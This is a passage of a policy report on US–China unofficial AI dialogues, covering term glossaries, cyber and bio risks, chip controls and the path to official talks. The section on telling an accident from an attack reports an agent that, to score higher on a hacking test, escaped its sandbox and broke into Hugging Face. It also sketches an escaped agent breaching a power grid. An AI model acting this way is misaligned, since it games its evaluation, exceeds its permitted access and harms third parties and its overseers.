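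Some American terms had no Chinese equivalent. Americans use "decision point" to mean a place and time at which a commander expects to make an important decision. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the closest Chinese concept is the decision itself, which a commander makes after receiving an order and working out what the superior intends. An American who asks where the decision points are in a Chinese plan may therefore get an answer about the chain of command.

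The teams have published their definitions in three batches:

- **August 2024.** Brookings released its first glossary on 30 August. The Chinese counterpart has 26 numbered entries.
- **March 2025.** At the 12th round, the two sides put forward 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added its nine on 15 March, and CISS published its report a week later.
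- **January 2026.** Brookings added one term on 20 January. It was almost certainly "loss of control", because CISS released a report on that term on the same day, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

Neither glossary is official. Brookings calls its definitions interim and notes that government policy overrides them. A few of the definitions would surprise specialists. "Existential risk" usually means a threat to the survival of humanity or its long-term future, but the American glossary's definition also covers an event that disables half of the world's infrastructure, even temporarily, so a long enough worldwide power failure could qualify.

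### Two terms that do not match

The American glossary defines loss of control as a situation in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Its examples of causes include systems that deceive people, improve themselves or copy themselves.

The Chinese definition of the equivalent word, *shikong*, is broader. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote it and noted that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI. According to Tsinghua CISS, people lose control of a system when they cannot effectively supervise it or intervene, but also when it fails to work towards the goals they intended. An AI agent that buys the wrong shares for an hour before its owner switches it off would fit the Chinese definition, but hardly the American one.

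Li also includes cases in which terrorists use an AI model to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. In these cases people have lost control of the knowledge, even though the model may be working normally and doing what its user asks. Li took this passage from a national framework on AI safety, so Chinese officials could plausibly use the term in the same way.

Suppose an extremist group uses a Chinese model to work out how to make a chemical weapon, and Beijing uses the new incident channel to warn of a "loss of control" involving the model. An American official thinking only of the Brookings definition would conclude that the developer can no longer stop the model. The official might start cutting network connections and searching American servers for copies, when the urgent task is to find the group and its materials.

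A promise could be misunderstood in the same way. If both governments promised to report every loss of control, the Americans might not think they had to report that terrorists had learned about weapons from an American model whose developer could still shut it down. Chinese officials who found out later could conclude that the Americans had acted in bad faith.

Translation also introduces errors. In the Chinese text of his report, Li warns that terrorists will exploit AI if people fail to manage it effectively, but the English version reads "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning. Li also suggests judging control over AI by legal tests for whether a state controls an armed group. Under one of these tests, "effective control", the state must have ordered the particular acts. An American engineer would probably take the phrase to mean that the system can be switched off.

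For autonomous weapons, by contrast, the American definition is broader. The American glossary counts any weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override.

The Chinese glossary divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which countries should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kill regardless of circumstances or targets, and learn in ways humans cannot predict. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control.

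A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself, but that its operator can call back, is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. It is not an unacceptable one by the Chinese definition, because someone can stop it. If China offered to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons, the ban would apply to little that any army wants, since few commanders would choose a weapon they could neither stop nor predict. But an American negotiator might think it covered drones like this one. Similarly, a Chinese officer who heard the Pentagon defend "autonomous weapons" might imagine machines that nobody can switch off.

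The glossaries can't prevent such mistakes by themselves, but an official can use them to work out which question to ask. Three weeks after the definitions came out, the teams were again trying to clarify the term "loss of control" in Munich.

### Interest without trust

The dialogue began in secret, but in June 2026, the month after the Beijing summit, Xiao and R. David Edelman presented its work publicly in Geneva. Edelman is an American member of the dialogue and a former US official. They spoke at the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, organised by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

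In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), recorded at the conference, Edelman described the session to Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre. Edelman had told the audience that AI was developing too fast for governments to keep up, and sensed a lot of anxiety in the room about where US–China relations were heading. Some delegates wanted an international agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy. Edelman doubted such a body could move fast enough and expected US–China talks to stay at the forefront.

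In the same conversation, Edelman said that the dialogue depended on "mutual interest", not "mutual trust". Both countries would suffer if an AI system set off a war that neither wanted, or if terrorists used one to make a biological weapon, so both have a reason to talk even if each assumes the other is hiding something. Edelman compared this with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow discussed shared dangers while remaining enemies.

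Of the other members, Xiao said that the dialogue had built trust among the experts, and Meserole described a "high trust environment". These accounts are compatible with Edelman's because Edelman was talking about governments, and researchers can come to trust each other over seven years without their defence ministries doing so.

This kind of arrangement works for glossaries, because an American can learn from CISS's definitions without trusting it, and can check many of them against published Chinese documents. But someone has to verify a promise not to deploy a certain weapon. Lu made a similar point about cyberspace, where countries agreed on norms of responsible behaviour but could not easily check who was following them, and ended up accusing each other.

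Shared interests can also change. A government that believed it was about to take a decisive lead in AI might decide it had less to gain from talking. Two sides that face a common danger must still decide how much to reveal about it, since details that help the other country prevent an accident may also show it a weakness.

Hass told Edelman that progress in the dialogue had been "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, then the talks would suddenly become much more productive. The terminology work fits this description. The teams had identified 25 overlapping terms by September 2023 but published no definitions for almost a year, then released most of the glossary at once. The delay may have been useful if that was when they realised a joint text would not work.

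Hass's account would also fit a failing dialogue. During a quiet period, even the participants cannot tell whether the dialogue will produce results, and outsiders do not know what happened at most of the meetings between 2020 and 2023. Hass recommends judging the official talks with the same patience but does not suggest how long to wait before deciding that they have stalled.

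## What did the participants discuss, and where did they disagree?

Judging by what they have published, American and Chinese participants largely agree about which dangers matter. They disagree more about how their countries should deal with those dangers, especially over chips and who writes the rules. The fullest Chinese statement is the collection of five essays that Tsinghua CISS published in June 2026. American participants have mostly published short commentaries and interviews. All of this material was meant for the public, so it is only a rough guide to what participants said in private.

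### The summer meetings

Samm Sacks told NPR that the discussions in Shanghai and Beijing conveyed "a sense of shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI". Sacks said people could speak candidly because they did not have to reach a public consensus. Sacks came away more convinced that the two countries have a lot in common on AI, despite the chip controls and the accusations of theft. No agenda for these meetings seems to be public, so it is hard to say which risks participants discussed most.

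Jack Shanahan told NPR that China sees itself as the underdog in AI. A country that is behind has a reason to avoid talks on AI, because any resulting limits might make the gap permanent. Shanahan thinks Chinese participants have become more willing to talk anyway because the technology has advanced and its risks are clearer.

David Edelman heard a similar complaint in the Brookings dialogue, that technology moves faster than government. Americans have said this for years, but Edelman told his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass that it was "a really important statement" to hear it from Beijing about its own government.

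### Cyberattacks

AI models can find weaknesses in software quickly and help unskilled attackers exploit them. Singer wrote in May that the American models Mythos and GPT-5.5 had already found flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be as capable. Hass said that threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, seemed the most pressing subject for the official talks.

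Xiao Qian agrees about the danger. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao proposes that the two governments name types of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber operations they consider unacceptable. Neither Singer nor Edelman takes up the idea of a negative list. Such a list would restrict both countries' intelligence agencies, which are unlikely to welcome it.

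The two sides are therefore close to agreement on criminals who attack banks, but less so on what they might do to each other. Chinese officials worry that someone could use Mythos against China, and ask why Anthropic denies them access to it for ordinary purposes, according to *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (Bloomberg, carried in Deccan Chronicle). Each side also distrusts the other's products. Xiao mentions American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, and a Chinese government database that reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

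### Biological weapons and non-state actors

The participants seem to agree most about biological weapons. Xiao fears that AI could give small groups, or even individuals, abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Edelman has heard the same concern from Chinese counterparts but was unsure whether Trump and Xi could discuss such a sensitive subject.

Singer wants the two countries to compare how they test models for such dangers, but to withhold the specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into them, because sharing it could spread dangerous information. Some of the best protection has little to do with AI. Singer mentions better physical security at biological laboratories, which other countries would have to adopt too.

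Both governments are comfortable talking about non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. In May, Scott Bessent said that the planned talks should keep powerful models away from such groups. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes this approach as attractive because it moves the conversation from military rivalry to a threat that both countries can accept as shared. Xiao also considers this the most promising area for early cooperation, and would include fraud and deepfakes.

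Agreeing on a method would be harder. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone, including criminals, can download and run them, and the developer cannot take them back. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would require Chinese companies to stop releasing the weights of their most powerful models.

Chinese experts are wary of any such demand. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan warned that AI security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, according to Concordia AI. Xiao lists possible American security reviews of Chinese open-weight models among the causes of mistrust. American and Chinese participants could both want to keep powerful models from terrorists but disagree about whether the next powerful model should be free to download.

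### Loss of control

The glossaries showed that the two sides understand "loss of control" slightly differently, but their practical proposals are similar. Singer would start with testing. For example, the two sides could discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release so that the developer can fix the problem. They would not reveal the techniques they use to extract sensitive data from a model. Xiao wants the two countries to move closer on testing methods, what developers should test before a release and how they report incidents. A joint technical working group would meet regularly.

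Singer sees evidence that China now takes extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Sun Chenghao, another CISS researcher, also puts loss of control on the agenda, but lists it with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the difficulty of explaining how large models work, which suggests that Sun is less alarmed than Singer, who focuses on catastrophe.

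The two sides may find it harder to agree on who sets the standards. Cai wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined. Bessent has said that Washington would build American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then spread them around the world. A test designed jointly by experts from the two countries might satisfy Cai, but it is not what Bessent described.

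Xiao also says researchers worry that taking part in technical discussions could make it harder for them to travel later or cause trouble for their employers. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries.

### An accident, a crime or an attack?

In both the June collection and the September article, Xiao worries most that a government will mistake a malfunction for a hostile act. Something close to such a malfunction has already happened. In the summer of 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, reported a break-in led by AI that was "different from anything we had handled before". About a week later OpenAI admitted that its own agent was responsible, according to Scientific American.

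China's Ministry of State Security described the Hugging Face incident in a public warning, which the newsletter Sinocism published in an edited machine translation. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. To get a higher score, the model found a previously unknown software flaw, broke out of the sealed test environment and reached the internet. It then worked out that Hugging Face probably held data related to the test, and broke in to get it. A Chinese state-directed outlet, quoted in ChinaTalk's *china on the hugging face incident*, stressed that nobody had ordered the attack.

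In that case both companies were American, and the one responsible came forward. In a hypothetical second case, an agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into the network of a company that runs part of China's power grid.

The grid company's engineers first notice something collecting passwords and moving between computers faster than a person could, so they can conclude that it is software. Hugging Face's investigators got this far, and even recognised the type of agent. But the engineers cannot know whether a person is directing the software, since criminals and intelligence agencies can use AI agents too.

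They trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States, but this doesn't show who sent it, because a gang in a third country could have rented the servers. Identifying the model as American wouldn't show who sent it either. Anthropic, for example, has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from using its models, but some apparently still do.

Next, the engineers consider the intruder's goal. It has copied technical drawings and tried to reach the system that controls the current. A spy would want the drawings and a saboteur the controls, but an AI agent might go after both because it has wrongly concluded that they will help it pass a test. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, made sense only to someone who knew about OpenAI's test.

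Safeguards on commercial models can delay the analysis of an attack. Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to examine the attack code, but their safeguards blocked the code because the providers could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Xiao cites this as evidence that international cooperation matters when AI fails, but it better supports the usefulness of open models, since Hugging Face could use GLM 5.2 without any help from the Chinese government.

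The engineers disconnect the affected computers but do not know whether copies of the agent are running elsewhere. If a second grid company reports a similar break-in that afternoon, the two break-ins could be a coordinated campaign or the same malfunction happening twice.

By evening, officials in Beijing are asking Washington for an explanation that American officials may not have. The developer may not have noticed that its agent escaped, or its lawyers may still be deciding what to admit. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap", because the people who understand the most advanced systems work mainly in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

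If Washington replies that the attack was an accident, Beijing learns little, because a government that had ordered it would say the same. The developer's test records might prove it was an accident, but they would also show China how the agent breaks into power grids.

Beijing must now decide how to respond. If the incident was an accident, the developer needs to shut the agent down. If it was a crime, Beijing needs help from American police, and if it was an attack, Beijing might need to retaliate. Waiting would give an attacker time to do more damage, but if Beijing retaliates for an accident, Washington will think that China attacked first.

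The danger depends mostly on how much time Beijing has to investigate. Disconnecting computers and changing passwords make sense whoever is responsible, and governments have tolerated each other's hacking for decades without going to war. A break-in that doesn't cut power would probably give investigators days or weeks. If the agent blacked out a city during a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing might have only hours, and its leaders would already be inclined to believe the worst.

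### Military AI and nuclear command

Qi Haotian, who teaches security studies at Peking University, wrote the longest essay in the June collection. Qi thinks that military AI becomes more dangerous as armed forces use it on a larger scale. A drone that misidentifies its target does limited damage, although the incident can still escalate. But when AI combines intelligence from a whole region and recommends strikes, a local clash may grow into a larger one before commanders understand what is happening.

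AI surveillance could help the stronger country find the other's nuclear weapons and tempt it to destroy them in a first strike. The weaker country may then feel that it must use its weapons or lose them. Qi recommends that both sides pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China has long had such a policy, but the United States has never adopted one.

Qi also sees a limit to the idea of human control. AI may filter the sensor data, estimate the enemy's intentions and rank the options long before a leader decides anything. A president who orders a launch because of a false warning from such a system is only formally in control.

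Sun's proposals build on the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Sun wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and suggests that Track Two participants discuss whether it should cover other strategic weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and says experts should instead examine each step in deploying nuclear weapons and deciding to use them, look for the specific risks, and identify red lines that both countries can accept.

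The two Chinese authors disagree about how fast to move on military AI. Qi would make it a core subject of official security talks, with the same standing as nuclear weapons. Sun warns against rushing into substantive military dialogue and sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks.

Qi compares Chinese policy papers with a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and finds the two compatible in spirit. But neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check whether people are in control, and Sun expects little openness on nuclear matters soon. Edelman fears that the two countries could drift into a conflict without realizing it, but he did not discuss command systems in the Geneva interview.

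### Disinformation

According to Dong Ting of CISS, disinformation has barely featured in US–China discussions of AI, except as an accusation. Dong worries that where trust is low, AI "collapses the time between suspicion and conviction". Someone can make a convincing fake video in minutes, but experts need days or weeks to examine it properly. If a fake showed an American ship ramming a Chinese fishing boat, crowds might protest and diplomats complain before anyone had checked it.

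Dong takes the hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one message from Nikita Khrushchev to John F. Kennedy took almost 12 hours to receive and decode. The hotline was set up the following year, and more than once it gave leaders a few extra hours to think, though it settled none of the Cold War's disputes.

Besides a few hours' consultation before either government responds, Dong proposes that each country's technical labels, which record where a video came from, remain readable in the other country. Xiao makes a similar suggestion. Dong also proposes that both governments put more official records online in machine-readable form, so that AI assistants have reliable sources when people ask about US–China relations.

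Neither Singer nor Edelman mentions disinformation, so it is unclear how American participants would respond. They would probably have few objections to compatible labels. The official records would be more contentious, because an American might see them as a way to fill AI systems with Beijing's version of events. The two governments would also struggle to agree on what counts as disinformation, since China censors much political criticism that is legal in the United States.

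### Different priorities

NPR reported that the United States has tended to focus on weaknesses in computer networks and possible loss of control of AI, and China on the Communist Party's hold on power and making its own hardware. Experts told NPR that this difference affects the Track Two talks and has lowered expectations of concrete results.

The CISS essays do not mention regime stability, which Chinese scholars have good reason to avoid discussing in public. Concerns about hardware are easier to document. By May, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each, according to reports that the Fudan University researchers cite. But the American government wanted a share of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing. The researchers say these conditions increased Chinese fears of tampering, and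 that China is unlikely to build critical computing systems on supplies it considers insecure.

Lu Chuanying, in the June collection, describes a deeper difference. American policy relies on a few companies building ever more powerful models to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn and reason across many fields. China focuses more on spreading AI through industry and public services, and its strategy documents do not use the term AGI. If Lu is right, it makes sense that Americans worry more about a single powerful system escaping, while the Chinese worry about securing a steady supply of chips. But the contrast may be fading. Xiao notes that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai have recently talked about AGI in public.

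Such differences can ruin a meeting if nobody deals with them in advance. This happened at the official AI talks in 2024, which Hass called "shambolic". In September, Xiao warned that rivalry could overshadow the new talks, and blamed both governments. Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asked for technical talks but had not published an agenda, so the Americans had to propose most of the items.

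### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Sarah Beran told NPR that AI is one of the hardest subjects to discuss because each side fears "chokepoints", technologies that the other could cut off. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the Chinese side of the problem to the Associated Press. If Washington wants China's help with the safety of the most advanced AI but restricts Chinese access to the computing power such systems need, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

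The United States could relax its limits on chip sales in return for China's promise of stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024.

The argument for keeping the controls is that limited access to chips is the main thing holding China back. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so benefits from the controls. There is also a practical objection to trading chips for promises. If China broke its promises, the United States could not take the chips back, and China could use them to build the systems the promises covered.

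Supporters of a trade can reply that the controls may not work for long and that, if so, it is better to get something for them now. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, warns that the controls could speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and make future controls less effective. Chinese-made chips already accounted for more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, according to the Fudan researchers.

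The case for the chip controls depends largely on how soon AI has its largest effects. If that happens in the next few years, a temporary American lead is very valuable and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s matters less. ChinAI points out that the controls' drawbacks matter more if those effects take a decade or longer to arrive.

But even if the controls are losing value, China may not offer much to have them relaxed. In May, H200 chips were available to Chinese buyers on certain terms, but none had reached them. Beijing might offer more for better chips or the equipment to make them, but Washington least wants to sell these. Singer's position also looks stronger without a way to check whether China is keeping its side of the bargain.

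In the September article, Xiao asks for much less, suggesting that the two governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. Xiao does not ask Washington to lift the existing ones. American officials could agree to this without giving up the chip controls, though it would limit their freedom to respond to events. The Fudan researchers set a more demanding standard, describing chips as the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity about the AI dialogue.

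### China's response to the call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026).

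Amodei wrote in his essay that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Chinese readers could reasonably conclude that he wanted both countries to slow down with the United States still ahead.

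Beijing responded to Amodei's essay within two days. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) pointed out, however, that Amodei does not speak for the American government. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

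The Global Times also quoted Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms policy, thought it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian told the newspaper that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiao's article of 3 September had been more hopeful. It cited as one encouraging sign a July post in which Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for urgent action on AI risks.

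These replies focus more on Amodei's motives than on whether AI agents could take over the internet. Chinese officials do not dismiss the danger, however. Around the same time, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The objection was mainly to the terms. Another analysis from Fudan University describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause that would apply to leading laboratories in several countries under the same conditions, with effective checks. Beijing might have found that easier to discuss, but it would still have had to let outsiders check its laboratories.

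Washington did not support a slowdown either. Trump played down calls for one and said "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Chinese experts quoted in Qi Xijia's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), another Global Times report, saw little difference between Johnson's position and Amodei's because they thought both men wanted to keep China behind.

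Sacks told NPR that it would be best for the two governments to take a more modest step and signal at a high level that they need to work together on AI safety and on cyber and biological risks. This would not require either country to slow down or change its policy on chips.

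## Have earlier unofficial talks changed official policy?

Americans involved in unofficial talks with China say the talks contributed to three official results: the return of military contacts after 2023, the first government talks on AI in May 2024, and a joint statement on nuclear weapons that November. Unofficial talks preceded all three, but that proves little by itself, because experts discuss so many subjects for so long that some unofficial talks will precede almost any agreement. Showing influence would require tracing an idea from a meeting into a government and giving a reason to think the government would not have reached it on its own.

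### Military contacts after the Pelosi visit

China suspended high-level military talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Sarah Beran told NPR that American officials first used Track Two dialogues to float ideas for resuming the talks, including how senior the participants should be and what they should discuss, and then negotiated through formal channels.

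Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks in November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California. By the time they met again in Lima, Peru, a year later, the two countries had restarted high-level communications, defence policy talks, maritime safety meetings and exchanges between regional commanders, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

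Beran's account is better evidence than most participants can offer, because Beran worked for the government that was negotiating, while people who submit proposals to a ministry usually have to guess what became of them. But it is one person's recollection, three years later, from the incoming head of an organisation that runs such dialogues. NPR's report does not identify the dialogues or describe how the Chinese participants replied.

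The two governments also had other ways to reach the same result. The White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2023) covers a meeting in Vienna in May 2023 between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. They could have discussed the military talks there. No dialogue could remove one obstacle, the American sanctions on China's defence minister, Li Shangfu. That June, Beijing refused a formal meeting between Li and the US defense secretary. Beijing removed Li from office in October, three weeks before Woodside.

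Beran claims only that the unofficial talks helped the two sides work out how to resume contact after Washington had decided it wanted to. The experts carried the US government's ideas, which is closer to a backchannel than to the independent problem-solving that Peter Jones recommends. This was still useful because Washington had made no formal offer and could have dropped the idea if the Chinese had reacted badly.

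### The official AI talks in Geneva

Biden and Xi also agreed at Woodside to hold government talks on AI. A former official who took part in Jack Shanahan's dialogue told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven results without Track Two. The former official said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to get comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders. That is plausible, but officials had plenty of other reasons to discuss AI. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and two weeks before Woodside both countries had signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain.

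*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS helped lay the groundwork for the official talks, but gives no example of an idea or a contact that passed from one to the other. Brookings itself was more cautious, saying shortly before the official talks in Geneva that the two teams had worked discreetly partly to help their governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Geneva was the first chance to see whether the teams had achieved that aim.

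American officials kept public expectations low. They told reporters the meeting would be an exchange of views on the technical risks of advanced systems, without aiming for particular results, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They also stressed that American policies were not up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). In private the delegation was more hopeful, four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

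The delegations met on 14 May 2024, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese.

The Americans wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control. The four attendees said the Chinese treated this as an academic question and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another American attempt to hold China back. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

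Each government published its own summary, and they issued no joint statement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. The Chinese foreign ministry also called the talks constructive but said it had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. It wanted the United Nations to lead on governing AI. Both sides accepted that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, which neither had disputed before.

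Scott Singer blames the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy specialists, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives much the same account. The official delegation lists show a less clear divide. China's delegation also included its science and industry ministries, its internet regulator and its economic planning agency, while Chhabra and Center held policy posts. Apart from the leaders, the lists name agencies rather than people, so it is hard to tell how many people on either side could have discussed the technical details.

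Ryan Hass puts more weight on preparation. In the Brookings podcast, he called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) describes months of preparation, but for the promise at Woodside. The governments may have prepared much more carefully for the announcement than for the talks themselves.

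This casts some doubt on the claim about groundwork, because Hass is a member of the Brookings dialogue. Its teams had been meeting for more than four years by then, yet the two governments still could not agree on what their own meeting was about.

One reason may be that the experts had been working on a different subject. Most of the first six terms they compared, in February 2024, concerned weapons or automation, and Brookings urged the governments to discuss military AI. But the American officials in Geneva wanted to concentrate on advanced AI systems in general, and neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the talks as focused on military uses, but the official summaries don't mention any. The Japan Times, however, reported that both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

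Closer preparation by experts would not have removed the main difficulty, which was that China wanted to discuss export controls and the United States did not. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as unaware of the risks of advanced AI as they claimed. If Remler is right, they understood the American concerns and chose to talk about chips. Sullivan thinks they did find loss of control a little abstract, because China was concentrating on practical uses of AI. Years of unofficial discussion can help to resolve a government's sincere doubts about a risk, but they help much less when that government has decided to bargain.

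Unofficial participants also cannot choose the official delegation, set its agenda or write its instructions, and those were the problems in Geneva. The governments never held a second round. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found it uninterested, and two years passed before the governments agreed to try again.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. The two countries had never said this jointly before. Shanahan told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

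Shanahan can cite a document as evidence. In spring 2024, at least six months before the Lima meeting, Brookings wrote that the American and Chinese teams had built "a common understanding" that humans, and not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Well-connected Chinese experts had therefore accepted almost the same principle that Xi later endorsed in public.

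Paul Scharre, a security analyst, pointed out in Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024) that Washington had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons, while China's military had not. By May 2024, American officials were openly pressing China and Russia to make the same pledge. China had to change its position and the United States did not, so the most useful evidence would come from Beijing.

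Very little public evidence links unofficial talks to the 2024 Biden–Xi agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Earlier that autumn, Beijing had refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that covered the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan how Beijing had changed its mind. Sullivan replied that he could not speak to China's decision-making. Asked again, he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now, and left reporters "to fill in the gaps".

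Sun Chenghao's essay in the June 2026 collection from Tsinghua CISS comes closest to a Chinese view on this question. Sun presents the nuclear statement as an achievement of the two presidents, and Track Two as a "supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks. Sun works for the institute that runs the dialogue with Brookings and so had reason to claim some credit for the statement, but did not. However, few Chinese scholars would want to suggest in print that they had persuaded Xi.

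Officials may also have been working on the idea for some time. Days before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). They made no such pledge at Woodside. If the newspaper's unidentified sources were well informed, though, the governments were discussing the principle a year before they announced it.

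Concordia AI credits the official talks in Geneva with producing the Lima statement. This is possible, and would mean the talks were less of a failure than their critics think. But the summaries of the Geneva meeting do not mention nuclear weapons, and diplomacy continued for six months between Geneva and Lima.

MacCarthy and Schonander offer a simpler explanation. They argue that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons, whatever the other did, and that the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. Sullivan's remarks in Lima fit this explanation, since he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. A promise that requires no change in policy is easier to explain than a real concession, though China had declined to make this one for at least two years.

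The evidence therefore does not support Shanahan's phrase "only possible." More likely, the unofficial talks showed each side that the other could accept the principle, which would have made it safer for officials to propose.

Long unofficial dialogue does not reliably lead to regular official talks. The Track 1.5 talks on nuclear strategy, which began in 2004, had the support of the US defense and state departments, and a Pentagon agency paid for almost all of them, according to Pacific Forum (2024). They stalled after the first Trump administration withdrew the money in 2019, and unofficial nuclear talks started again after the pandemic. Official talks on nuclear arms resumed briefly in November 2023 and then stalled, The Express Tribune reported. After two decades of unofficial talks, the two governments still had no regular official dialogue on nuclear weapons.

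### A Cold War case with better records

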